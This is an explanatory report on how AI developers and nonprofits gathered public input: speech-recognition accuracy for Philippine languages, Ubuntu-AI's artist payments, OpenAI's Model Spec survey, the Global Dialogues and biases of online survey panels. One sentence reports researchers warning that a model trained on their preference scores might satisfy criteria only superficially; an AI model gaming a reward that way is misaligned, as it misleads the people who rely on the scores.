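Researchers measure the accuracy of speech recognition by comparing a transcript with what the speaker said. The character error rate is the number of letters that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the transcript, divided by the number of letters in the correct text. The word error rate applies the same calculation to words. It is usually higher, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. In the teacher example, the word error rate is one in eight, or 12.5%.

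OpenAI knew that Whisper's accuracy varied by language. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced the software, lists its error rates by language. Whisper has a setting for Tagalog but none for Binisaya or Hiligaynon. A user can pick the closest supported language, as the researchers did for unsupported languages in *Fleurs-SLU* (2025), but then Whisper transcribes the speech as if it were in that language.

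Whisper's transcripts can be unusable even in languages it officially supports. In the *Fleurs-SLU* tests, its character error rate was 208% for Amharic, a supported language spoken in Ethiopia. The rate can exceed 100% because the software can add text that nobody said.

The table gives published error rates for Binisaya. The recordings come wholly or partly from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in 102 languages.

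| System | Characters wrong | Words wrong | Published in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, by Meta | 4.4% | – | *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) |
| MMS, tested again | 4.3% | – | *BuzzASR* (2026) |
| Omni 7B | 4.5% | – | *BuzzASR* |
| Best BuzzASR model for Binisaya | 5.9% | – | *BuzzASR* |
| Whisper | 15.4% | – | *BuzzASR* |
| Qwen3 | 16.7% | – | *BuzzASR* |
| Cohere | 61.7% | – | *BuzzASR* |
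| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | – | 10.6% | *FireRedAudio* (2026) |
| FireRedAudio | – | 12.3% | *FireRedAudio* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, by Google | – | 13.7% | *FireRedAudio* |

The two columns of percentages are not comparable. The scores for Qwen3 and Cohere may also look somewhat worse than they should, because in the *BuzzASR* tests the researchers standardised the text of the other systems' transcripts before counting errors, but did not do so for these two.

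Meta published MMS in May 2023, four months before Rappler launched aiDialogue, and MMS's error rate for Binisaya was less than a third of the one later measured for Whisper. The best character error rates in the 2026 tests are almost the same as Meta's. Rappler's trouble with Binisaya therefore came at least partly from the choice of software, although Whisper was the obvious choice in a programme run by OpenAI. The version of Whisper in the 2026 tests may, however, differ from the one Rappler used.

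MMS and Whisper work differently, which may affect how easy their errors are to spot. MMS matches short slices of sound to letters, so its mistakes often look like misspellings. Whisper also predicts which words are likely to come next, much as a chatbot does. This helps when the sound is unclear and Whisper handles the language well. If it handles the language poorly, it can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said.

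Real discussions are harder to transcribe than the test recordings because people in a focus group interrupt each other and many Filipinos switch between English and another language mid-sentence. FLEURS contains no Hiligaynon, the language many people in Iloilo speak at home, so these tests provide no error rate for it.

Even the best word error rate in the table, 10.6%, leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding. At 120 words a minute, an hour of discussion contains 7,200 words, of which about 760 would be wrong. Most of these errors would be harmless, such as a misspelled name, but a missing "not" counts the same in the error rate. For a public consultation, a more useful measure would be the share of statements whose meaning changed, which only people who speak the language can judge.

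### Ubuntu-AI paid people for their work

OpenAI had asked for public deliberation on matters such as which questions a chatbot should refuse. According to the University of Michigan's *Ubuntu-AI*, Ron Eglash, who led the Ubuntu-AI team, proposed to work on the economics of AI instead, and OpenAI agreed. To make AI democratic, he wanted ordinary working people to eventually own the technology.

The team says African artists face a double bind. If they let AI companies use their work, the companies may profit without paying them, but if they refuse, AI systems will have little information about African art. When the team asked an AI-driven website for example questions about African art, most of its suggestions were about Europe, such as when African art began to influence Picasso.

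*Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023) describes how the platform was meant to work. An artist uploads a picture of a piece and describes how and why they made it. They also write questions that somebody might ask an AI system and whose answers should lead to their work, such as which plants provide the dyes for adinkra, a printed cloth from Ghana. Developers can use these questions to test whether a model has learned anything from the collection. Artists have a good reason to write useful questions, because a correct answer could bring them a customer.

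A company that wants the whole collection has to pay into a fund for the artists. Visitors can also follow a link to buy a piece, or contact the artist to negotiate a licence for the image.

### How the team found 400 artists

Local project managers in Africa worked with art and design collectives to recruit 400 contributors from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. Non-governmental organisations, such as textile guilds and groups that support craftswomen, kept lists of genuine artists and sent out the invitations. The team recruited this way because it could not have vetted large numbers of individual applicants itself.

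This also guarded against duplicate accounts, which Inclusive.AI's email sign-up did little to prevent. It is much harder for one person to register with a weavers' guild as several weavers than to sign up with several email addresses. The guild may also be able to help members without a computer photograph and upload their work.

The disadvantage is that the organisations decide who hears about the project. A carver who belongs to no association, or has fallen out with the people who run one, is unlikely to be invited. The 400 are therefore not a representative sample of African artists, but they didn't need to be, because the team wanted to collect their work, not to estimate what African artists think.

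### A lottery or $100 each

The team set aside $40,000 of its $100,000 grant for the artists. Each week for 40 weeks, it planned to pay $1,000 to an "artist of the week" chosen by lottery. Nayebare and colleagues reasoned that if 40,000 people contributed, equal shares would come to only $1 each, less than the cost of sending the money. They also saw the lottery as a modern version of the African tradition of pooling resources, and planned to let groups of artists combine their tickets and split any winnings.

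With 400 contributors, however, equal shares would have been $100 each, which is enough to be worth sending. A lottery with 40 different winners would have given each artist a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 and left 360 with nothing. The average payment would have been the same, but a potter who needs to buy clay this month might well prefer a certain $100.

A later version of the report, *Ubuntu-AI* (Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues, 2023), no longer mentions the lottery and states that the team has distributed more than $40,000. That is about $100 each if there were already nearly 400 contributors. The report doesn't describe how the team divided the money. Neither version gives the artists' income from sales or licences, or names a company that has paid for the collection. The payments are good evidence that money can attract contributors, but they don't show that the platform can support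 itself without a grant.

### What stood in the artists' way

Selling the pieces themselves was difficult because shipping from Africa to the United States uses up much of the profit. Eglash was also concerned about the carbon emissions from shipping. The team therefore considered a partnership in which Detroit workshops would make products from African designs. Micheal Nayebare, who coded the platform, had already interviewed artisans in Detroit about AI.

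Selling data had a different drawback. In *AI governance through fractal scaling*, Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) cite growing evidence that people who sell their data earn very little from it. One picture adds almost nothing to a model trained on millions, so a company loses little if the creator refuses to sell it. They also note that large companies can afford to buy whole image archives, and that OpenAI has made a licensing agreement with the stock-photo company Shutterstock.

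The team therefore concentrated on licences for individual images. It favoured neural style transfer, in which software redraws one picture in the style of another, such as a photograph of Barack Obama in the style of Van Gogh. The user chooses the picture that supplies the style, so it is clear whom to pay. An image generator trained on millions of pictures blends what it has learned from many of them, so it is much harder to work out how much each artist contributed.

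Artists can also price a single picture more easily than a tiny share of a data set. An architect who wants to base a building on one weaver's baskets can't simply replace her with a stock-photo archive. But this depends on customers who want a particular artist's work and will pay for it, when ordinary image generators can imitate a general "African style" for next to nothing.

### A payment is not a vote

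Being paid for a picture gives an artist some control over it. A basket maker in Ghana can refuse a licence, ask for more money or find another buyer. But she gets no say in how ChatGPT describes her religion, or in whether an image generator draws every African village as poor. Participants in the other pilots could give opinions on such questions, though OpenAI was free to ignore them, while Ubuntu-AI's artists kept the money they received whatever OpenAI decided.

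Eglash and colleagues argue that ownership comes first. If a few companies or authoritarian states control what AI does to jobs and markets, they write, rules about what it may say will not make a society democratic. They call a democracy limited to voting "shallow". The argument has force, since someone who loses their income to an image generator gains little from voting on what it may produce. But owning a collection of African art doesn't give anyone power over the large models that most people use, and many disputes about those models, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice, have nothing to do with who supplied the data.

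Moats and Ganguly see Ubuntu-AI as evidence that public participation doesn't have to focus on one general-purpose model. People can help shape a smaller system built for a purpose they know well. That makes it easier to decide whom to ask, but doesn't settle who should set the rules for general-purpose models.

Artists had few ways to make joint decisions, even about the platform itself. They could comment on one another's work, but discussion forums and deliberation software were still to come. Nayebare and colleagues acknowledge that the "more democratic" part was "relatively shallow" so far, and eventually want to give contributors ownership and control.

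The choice between a lottery and equal shares would have made a good first vote because the question was simple, the result could have been binding, and it would have affected the artists themselves. The team also had a complete list of the people concerned, which OpenAI's programme as a whole lacked, so it could have invited all 400 to vote or drawn a probability sample.

### Four barriers to taking part

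The term "digital divide" covers several problems that need different solutions. People may have no internet connection, not use the platforms where researchers recruit, speak a language the tools handle badly, or have no good reason to take part.

| Barrier | Rappler | Ubuntu-AI |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Partly addressed, with face-to-face groups | Partly addressed, if local organisations helped people upload their work |
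| Absent from recruitment platforms | Addressed, through events and readers | Addressed, through local managers and arts organisations |
| No shared language | Attempted, but Whisper made serious errors | Little sign of a solution in the team's reports |
| No reason to take part | Appealed to interest in public affairs | Addressed, with payments and the chance of sales |

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that 73% of people in the Philippines are connected to the internet. An online panel cannot reach the other 27%, roughly 30 million people. The government is expanding broadband across the country's 7,000 islands and offering free Wi-Fi in places such as schools and health centres. This will help with internet access but not necessarily with the other barriers.

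Most Filipinos who are online have probably never joined a survey panel. Rappler could reach some of them because it already had readers and contacts around the country. But people who follow a news site known for investigating disinformation may be more worried about technology companies than other Filipinos are. That bias would be the opposite of the one in some other pilots, whose online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI. If someone combined the samples, the two biases would cancel out only by luck.

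Payment can motivate people to take part, but what they give in return depends on the task. Ubuntu-AI paid for pictures and descriptions, which customers and other artists can judge. If a team pays for opinions, some people will type whatever finishes the survey fastest. Unpaid sessions favor people who can spare the time. A student can easily give up ninety minutes in the evening, but for a street vendor that may be the busiest part of the day.

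Language would be an even greater obstacle to a spoken consultation in some of the countries where Ubuntu-AI recruited. In the *FireRedAudio* tests, the lowest word error rate was 24% for Ganda, a major language of Uganda, and 29% for Luo, which millions of people speak in Kenya. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates were 43% for Ganda and 40% for Luo. Ubuntu-AI avoided part of this problem because a picture of a basket needs no transcription, but its artists also had to write descriptions and questions, and neither version of the report mentions translation. If the platform introduces forums and votes, a weaver who speaks only Ganda will need an interpreter or a guild colleague to type for her.

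## OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec survey and the Global Dialogues

When OpenAI published the results of the ten pilots in January 2024, it also announced a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. The team would build a system for collecting public input and encoding it into OpenAI's models. It would also keep working with the grant teams, including on pilots that used their prototypes to steer models.

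Two later exercises recruited people from far more countries than most of the pilots did. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, runs the Global Dialogues, which include about 1,000 people from about 60 countries in each round.

### Whom OpenAI surveyed

OpenAI's survey was about the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future. In August 2025, it published its first attempt at the whole process, from collecting opinions to changing the rules.

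The company recruited through an online platform and required participants to read English, though they could explain their answers in their own language. The data set's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data sets, lists 1,012 participants. Of these, 362 lived in the United States, 142 in Mexico, 136 in South Africa, 117 in the Netherlands, 81 in Chile and 76 in the United Kingdom. India had 38 participants, a third as many as the Netherlands, although its population is about 80 times as large. Nine of the 19 countries together had at most 19 participants. No participants lived in China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil.

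The imbalance could easily change a result. If 80% of the American participants supported a rule and 40% of the others did, 54% of the sample would support it. The United States has only about 4% of the world's population, and giving Americans that weight would reduce support to 42%.

OpenAI paid participants $60 for an introductory survey and their first five prompts, then $30 for each of up to 15 more, with a $90 bonus for finishing them all within a week. The median prompt took 22 minutes, so the later ones paid about $80 an hour, compared with the $12 to $15 that Collective Dialogues had offered. At these rates, the 18,384 assessments in the data would have cost about $460,000 before bonuses, nearly half the combined value of the ten grants.

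### Two rankings of four answers

OpenAI used AI to help write questions that a user might ask on subjects where people's values differ. Participants ranked four possible answers to each question, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI says it generated three of the four answers to express different opinions and added one from its model GPT-4o.

In one example, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A weighs the environment, health, ethics and culture. B says the choice is up to the individual, C defends beef as part of many cultures' heritage, and D says people should definitely stop. Of the fourteen participants who ranked these answers, seven put A first, five put B first, one put C first and one had A and B tied.

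Participants ranked the answers twice, first by their own preference and then by what would be best for the world. Most gave similar rankings both times, but the person who preferred C put it last for the world and moved D up from last place to second. None of the 2023 pilots had separated these two questions so explicitly. The difference matters because a company might let people have the answers they like, but it needs some idea of the common good to set a default for everyone.

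Participants also flagged unacceptable answers and said whether the question had one correct answer. They said it did in 29% of the assessments, even though OpenAI had picked questions it considered open to different values. In 41%, they said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot such a question. OpenAI therefore learned more about how people judge contentious questions than about the chatbot behaviour that affects them most often.

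### How OpenAI compared the rankings with its rules

To find out whether the public agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same four answers by the Spec's rules. OpenAI calls this tool the Model Spec Ranker. OpenAI then measured how often people agreed with the ranker, rather than declaring a winning answer for each question. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

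Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random guessing would have scored 50%. Some comparisons were also easy, because the survey deliberately included one-sided answers. In the beef example, one answer was an order to give up beef. Most people ranked it last or tied for last, and rules that favour balanced answers would probably put it there too. Agreement in easy cases like this doesn't show that people agree with the rules in harder ones.

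OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker had learned from data on human preferences before it saw the Spec. It may have predicted what people like instead of applying the rules. OpenAI could have checked this by asking the same model to rank the answers without the Spec. If people still agreed with its rankings 80% of the time, we could learn little about the Spec from that figure.

### Which changes OpenAI made

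OpenAI tried two methods of finding possible changes where participants and the ranker disagreed most. In the first, a researcher read the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. A model then judged whether participants' explanations supported, contradicted or were unrelated to each proposal. In the second, a model proposed the wording, and the software kept the proposals that brought the ranker's order closer to the participants'.

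The automatic method can handle many more participants, but it missed some subtleties. A researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automatic method did not pick this up. The method also depends on which model does the ranking, since another model might interpret the same sentence differently, and the new wording might then make no difference.

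OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something OpenAI already intended but had worded loosely in the Spec, from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. It also said public input was less likely to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, especially those that apply across OpenAI's whole platform.

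OpenAI says practical challenges kept it from adopting some of the proposals. During the review, it considered whether looser rules might allow mass manipulation, and it cited targeted political persuasion as an example of a risk that participants had not been asked to weigh. On erotica, it noted that participants had judged answers without considering children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

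These are reasonable concerns, and someone ranking four answers to a single question has little reason to think about what happens when millions of people get the same answer. But OpenAI designed the task that way. It could have shown participants the arguments about mass persuasion and asked them to rank the answers again, much as Collective Dialogues let people read reasons for and against a policy before the final vote. It also didn't ask participants whether they approved of the new wording, so nobody knows whether the changes matched what they had meant.

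LLMBase, a site that covers AI news, observes that organisations can more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values. For example, the survey led OpenAI to change the wording of its rules, which none of the 2023 pilots had done, but the company followed its own judgment where participants wanted something it considered risky.

### A sequel on why people prefer an answer

Besides ranking answers, participants rated criteria for a good answer, such as "cite studies" or "avoid taking sides". They scored each criterion from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this) and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these ratings to build a scoring system for answers. The study, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in January 2026, appears to be the company's latest public follow-up to the survey.

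An answer's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, divided by the highest score possible. The points for a criterion are

average rating × ⁴√*n*

where *n* is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that many people rated, but not much more. Sixteen people who give a criterion an average of +5 contribute 5 × 2 = 10 points. One person who writes a criterion and rates it +10 also contributes 10 points. The second case was common, because nobody except the author saw a criterion that a participant had added. A single participant could therefore have as much influence on a score as sixteen others who felt half as strongly on average.

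The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four criteria per question, using a language model to help merge and select criteria that did not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the group's dominant views. In one example, some people wanted an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal to avoid religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The shorter list included neither request.

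To test the scores, the team recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. For each question, these participants ranked the answer that the original participants had liked best and two rewritten versions of it, only one of which used the criteria. The researchers averaged each answer's position to get one ranking for the whole group. An average like this can pick a different winner from a majority vote. If six people rank the answers A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, then B comes first with an average position of 1.6, compared with 1.8 for A, although six of the ten people prefer A.

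When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. They are useful for describing an average preference but leave a lot of disagreement between individuals unexplained.

On the four answers from the original survey, the full set of criteria ordered only 61% of pairs as the group did, well below the 80% agreement OpenAI had reported between participants and the Model Spec Ranker. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, OpenAI's ranker was a better predictor of people's choices than the criteria those people had written and rated, perhaps because of what it had learned in training.

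Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a tool for research and diagnosis, and warn that a model trained to maximise them might learn to meet the criteria only superficially. They used the scores to compare several versions of GPT-5 but do not report changing a model as a result. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

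### Global Dialogues: regional quotas and seven languages

The Global Dialogues resemble the Collective Dialogues pilot much more closely than OpenAI's survey does. Like the pilot, they use the Prolific panel and Remesh software. CIP launched them publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and asks some of the same questions in every round to track how opinion changes. Repeating questions is a sensible response to one of OpenAI's lessons from 2023, that many teams had seen public opinion shift often, sometimes from one day to the next.

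*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), a case study on Prolific's own website, describes the recruitment. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. Southeast Asia, with 8.5% of the world's people, gets 8.5% of the sample. Prolific also sets quotas for country and sex where it has many members, but where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place until none are left.

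The regional quotas prevent Americans from dominating the sample, as they could in an open study on Prolific. But under the first-come rule, one or two countries can fill most of a region's quota. The Southeast Asian quota, for example, could be filled largely by Filipinos and Malaysians, with hardly anyone from Indonesia, the region's most populous country.

CIP uses software, and people who adapt the wording to each culture, to translate its questions into seven languages. During a session, which Banks says lasts 30 minutes, Remesh translates what participants write so that others can react in their own language. Participants therefore don't need to read English, though people who speak none of the seven languages still can't take part.

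### How closely the sample matches the world

The best evidence about the Global Dialogues' samples comes from within CIP. Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, scores seven rounds by comparing them with population figures from the United Nations and the Pew Research Center. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* is its share of the population, the score is

1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

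A perfect match scores 1. Suppose half of a population lives in the countryside but only 20% of the sample does. The rural share is 30 percentage points too low and the urban share 30 points too high, so the score is 1 − ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7. The organisers would have to replace 30% of the sample to match the population.

| Traits compared | Average score, seven rounds |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
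| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 |
| Country, sex and age | 0.34 |

The score falls as the groups become narrower. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a sample of 1,000 cannot cover all 2,699 combinations of country, sex and age. Hadfield calculates that even an ideally chosen sample of that size would score only 0.79. But the Global Dialogues score less than half of that.

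The seventh round, the latest in his data, had 1,022 participants from 65 countries and scored 0.58 for representativeness by country. The fourth round scored higher, at 0.64, with only 57 countries. Adding countries does little for representativeness if each contributes only a few people and the most populous countries remain underrepresented.

Organisers can correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily. In the example above, each rural participant would count 2.5 times and each urban participant 0.625 times. But this makes the result depend more on which few rural people happened to take part. A weighted sample of 1,000 would be only as precise as an unweighted random sample of 640.

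Weighting reduces the effective sample size much more in the Global Dialogues. Weighting an average round of 1,075 people by country and urban or rural home leaves an effective sample of about 96, because so few participants live in the countryside. In a random sample, that reduction would raise the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 10. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of a group with no participants.

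Hadfield gives an effective sample of 189 for country, sex and age, and attributes the loss to weighting. By his formula, weighting alone would have left about 350. The rest of the drop implies that his calculation excluded nearly half of the participants because it could not match them to a group in the population figures. It would be worth finding out why those matches failed before assuming that the method always reduces the sample this much.

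The small effective samples also make it hard to track changes in opinion. With 96 effective participants per round, support for a rule would have to change by about 14 percentage points between two rounds before the organisers could be reasonably sure the change was not due to chance. CIP plans to add panels that follow the same people over time, which would make smaller changes easier to detect.

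Hadfield compares the Global Dialogues with the World Values Survey, which uses probability samples and averages 57,600 participants per wave. The World Values Survey scored only 0.20 for country, sex and age because it covered fewer countries, but its effective sample was about 5,700. It therefore provides much more information about the countries it covers, though it is slower and more expensive. Banks says a round of the Global Dialogues takes one or two weeks from writing the questions to the first results.

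The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) counts participants less carefully than Hadfield does. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of 2025, reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues across more than 70 countries. Hadfield counts about 7,500 in seven rounds, none with more than 1,280 people. The higher total may include other projects or people who started a session without finishing it.

### Compared with the 2023 pilots

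| | 2023 pilots | OpenAI's survey | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants outside the US | From none to all, depending on the team | 64% | About 95%, if the regional quotas held |
| Languages | Mostly English, with Philippine languages at Rappler | English questions, answers in any language | Seven, with live translation |
| Deliberation | Yes in some, such as Deliberation at Scale | No | Limited |
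| Effect on models or rules | No reported effect on OpenAI's models | Some new wording in the Model Spec | Influence reported by CIP, but no specific change named |

CIP calls the Global Dialogues deliberative because participants see one another's answers and vote on them. But participants have little time to hear an objection, reply and reconsider in half an hour with hundreds of strangers. In Deliberation at Scale, participants talked directly to each other in small groups, and the Collective Dialogues pilot gave the public a second session to criticise a draft. The Global Dialogues gained reach and speed partly by leaving out such steps.

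The Global Dialogues' influence is also harder to trace than that of OpenAI's survey. CIP invites companies and governments to become "committed audiences" that promise to take the results into account, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute did so for its earlier assemblies in 2023 and 2024. In its review of 2025, CIP says that Meta, the Canadian AI company Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry used the Dialogues' findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate, but it doesn't name a rule that any of them changed.

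CIP also tries to influence models by turning public opinion into tests. Its research director, Zarinah Agnew, describes evaluating models against the dialogues. In a separate project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI. The project produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70% agreement across the political groups. A developer can run such a test on every new model without consulting the public again, though the criteria will gradually go out of date.

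### What became of quadratic voting

Neither OpenAI's survey nor the Global Dialogues used quadratic voting or voting tokens. CIP kept the idea of bridging support, and Remesh participants simply vote on statements. OpenAI ran its survey on its own labelling platform and didn't mention any of the ten prototypes when describing its method. The survey most closely resembles Case Law for AI Policy, which had also planned to have crowd workers rate possible answers to difficult requests.

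OpenAI kept one feature of Inclusive.AI by letting people show how strongly they felt, on a scale from −10 to +10. But Inclusive.AI participants had a budget of tokens and had to take some away from one option to give more to another. OpenAI's survey had no budget, so participants could rate every criterion +10 or −10. As a result, people who habitually choose extreme numbers had more influence than people who choose moderate ones.

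One enthusiast can also outweigh several mild opponents when ratings are averaged. If four people rate a criterion −2 and a fifth rates it +10, the average is +0.4, and an answer earns points for meeting it. If the same numbers were tokens in a quadratic vote, the four opponents would have about 5.7 votes (4 × √2) against the enthusiast's 3.2 or so (√10), and the criterion would lose.

Hadfield does suggest using square roots to allocate places in a sample, for organisers who want reliable results for small countries as well as large ones. If places were allocated by the square root of population, India would get about nine times as many participants as the Netherlands, instead of 80 times as many.

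## What an online survey panel can and cannot represent

At least four of the 2023 pilots recruited participants through Prolific, and the Global Dialogues still do. A team can balance such a sample by age, sex or country fairly easily, but balancing it by attitude to AI is much harder, although attitude probably affects more answers about chatbots than age or sex does.

In January 2024, OpenAI reported that some teams' online recruits leaned optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of AI models' behaviour in general. A sample with too many optimists can therefore overstate approval of a whole series of rules. This probably happened in the Collective Dialogues pilot, where too few participants were worried about AI.

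This bias distorts rankings less than percentages. If optimism adds ten points to support for every option, the favourite stays the same, but a rule that needs 75% support could pass when only 65% of the public wants it.

### Where the optimists come from

Panel members select themselves by signing up, by choosing among the studies on offer, and sometimes by quitting before the end. A study's title can influence who chooses it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that the title of its Prolific study, "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", may have attracted people who already knew about AI and found it interesting.

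*Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans with AI. Those who said they probably would join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't, with average scores of 3.63 and 3.13. They were also more often men and leaned further to the right. The two groups did not differ significantly in education, so a quota for education would not have corrected the imbalance. The study only recorded what people said they would do, and most panels have no AI members. The findings may still be relevant to the pilots because several of them asked people to talk to an AI.

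Moats and Ganguly note that OpenAI itself suggested people anxious about AI were less willing to take part, and they think such people may need a human moderator. In a chatbot interview like the one in Democratic Fine-Tuning, people who distrust chatbots have to share their views with one for that distrust to be counted.

### Why quotas leave the difference in place

Suppose a study needs 40 Republican women over 60. One such woman answers surveys on her laptop most evenings and asks ChatGPT for recipes. Her neighbour, also a Republican over 60, pays her bills in person and has never seen a chatbot. Only the first woman can be recruited through an online panel, but the quota counts her as representing both.

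Adding more quotas helps only if the team knows which traits matter. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, point out that this varies by question. American men and women differ in how well they think they understand politics, but not in how often they vote, so a quota for sex would matter for a question about political understanding but hardly at all for one about voting. A quota also needs a reliable population figure as its target, which the census provides for age but not for trust in technology companies.

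*Who are the online panelists* (Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually direct evidence of how panel members in France differ from other people. It used an official survey that drew its sample at random from a national register. Of the survey's 14,892 respondents, 712 belonged to an online panel or had in the past. Everyone answered the same questionnaire, so the researchers could compare these people with the rest of the country.

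The panel members were weighted to match French internet users on age, sex, education, standard of living, family situation and size of town, but large differences remained. Among the weighted panel members, 21% had expressed political opinions online, compared with 12% of all internet users, and 18% had taken part in an online vote or consultation on a civic issue, compared with 10%. Taking part in such a consultation is close to what the pilots asked people to do, so a panel probably overstates how willing the public is to do it.

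Heavy internet use does not explain these gaps. When Legleye and colleagues compared people who went online equally often, panel members were still about 1.6 times as likely as non-members to do either of these things. 78% of members gave money as a reason for joining, but those who joined only for money behaved much like the others. The survey covered only France and had no questions about attitudes toward AI. It also did not separate commercial panels from other kinds, though commercial panels have far more members.

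### How a tiny correlation becomes a five-point error

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng has shown how the error in a survey depends on who takes part. For the average of any opinion,

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

- ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part.
- *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample.
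- σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, it is 0.5.

Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States take part. Then *f* is about 0.0000038, and the square root is about 510. If the correlation is 0.0002, the error is 0.0002 × 510 × 0.5, or about 0.051, so a survey of an evenly divided public would show about 55% support.

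A correlation of 0.0002 is small mainly because hardly anyone takes part. In this example, the sample includes 551 of the 130 million supporters and 449 of the 130 million opponents, so supporters are 23% more likely to take part. A difference that large between people who like AI and people who don't would be unsurprising in a study about AI.

The average from a random sample of *n* people is typically off by σ/√*n*, which equals 0.051 when *n* is about 96. The team therefore learns as much about average opinion from the 1,000 volunteers as it would from 96 people chosen at random, if all 96 answered.

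Recruiting more volunteers by the same route would not reduce the error. If supporters remain 23% more likely to take part, the correlation rises as the sample grows, and a survey of 10,000 would also give 55%. Its usual margin of error would shrink from three points to one, because that margin covers only random sampling error. Langer Research Associates (2026) quotes guidance from the American pollsters' association that it is "misleading" to report a margin of sampling error for people who selected themselves.

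The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how accurate the Collective Dialogues votes were. The medical policy had 75% support among about 1,000 participants, but about 66% after weighting to match the public's attitudes to AI. If 66% is right, the vote was as accurate as a random sample of about 28 people. In most surveys, however, researchers don't know the true figure, so they can't calculate the correlation and subtract the error.

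### Panels compared with other samples

Surveys on other subjects show how large the errors tend to be. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online surveys of Americans in 2021. Three used probability panels, whose members joined after a random invitation, and three used opt-in samples, which people join of their own accord. *Online Panel Sample Quality* (Mercer 2024) lists Prolific as opt-in. Across 28 figures that Pew could check against reliable sources, the average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Even the most accurate opt-in sample had a larger average error (5.0 points) than the least accurate probability panel (3.0 points).

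*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of Americans surveyed in late 2024 with the same questions about AI. One sample had 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "representative sample" option. The other had 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos and other companies, with quotas that also covered education, income and region.

| | Prolific | Ipsos and others |
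|---|---|---|
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Worked with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Had no religion | 36% | 22% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

The samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. Prolific members saw less risk in AI but also showed less moral concern for it, so their attitudes toward AI weren't more positive across the board.

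The Ipsos sample also came from commercial panels, so these differences do not measure how closely Prolific's sample matches the public. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on a probability panel, reports that 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT in 2024 and 34% in 2025. The questions were different, but these figures are much closer to the 29% of the Ipsos sample who had talked with an AI than to the 64% of the Prolific sample.

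Experience with AI has some advantages. Only 11% of the Prolific sample believed sentient AI already existed, compared with 17% of the other sample. People who use chatbots may also have a better idea of what a proposed rule would do. But a team that consults them for this reason should describe them as experienced users rather than as the public.

GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) uses 2023 data from Germany to compare 1,768 volunteers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram with 800 people from a random national survey. The share who used ChatGPT regularly was twice as high among the volunteers. The relative difference between the samples averaged 37% across all the answers about ChatGPT use, but 15% on attitudes to AI. A 15% relative difference is like finding 46% agreement instead of 40%. Recruiting through advertisements therefore distorted estimates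 of ChatGPT use more than estimates of attitudes to AI. The same may not hold for a paid panel.

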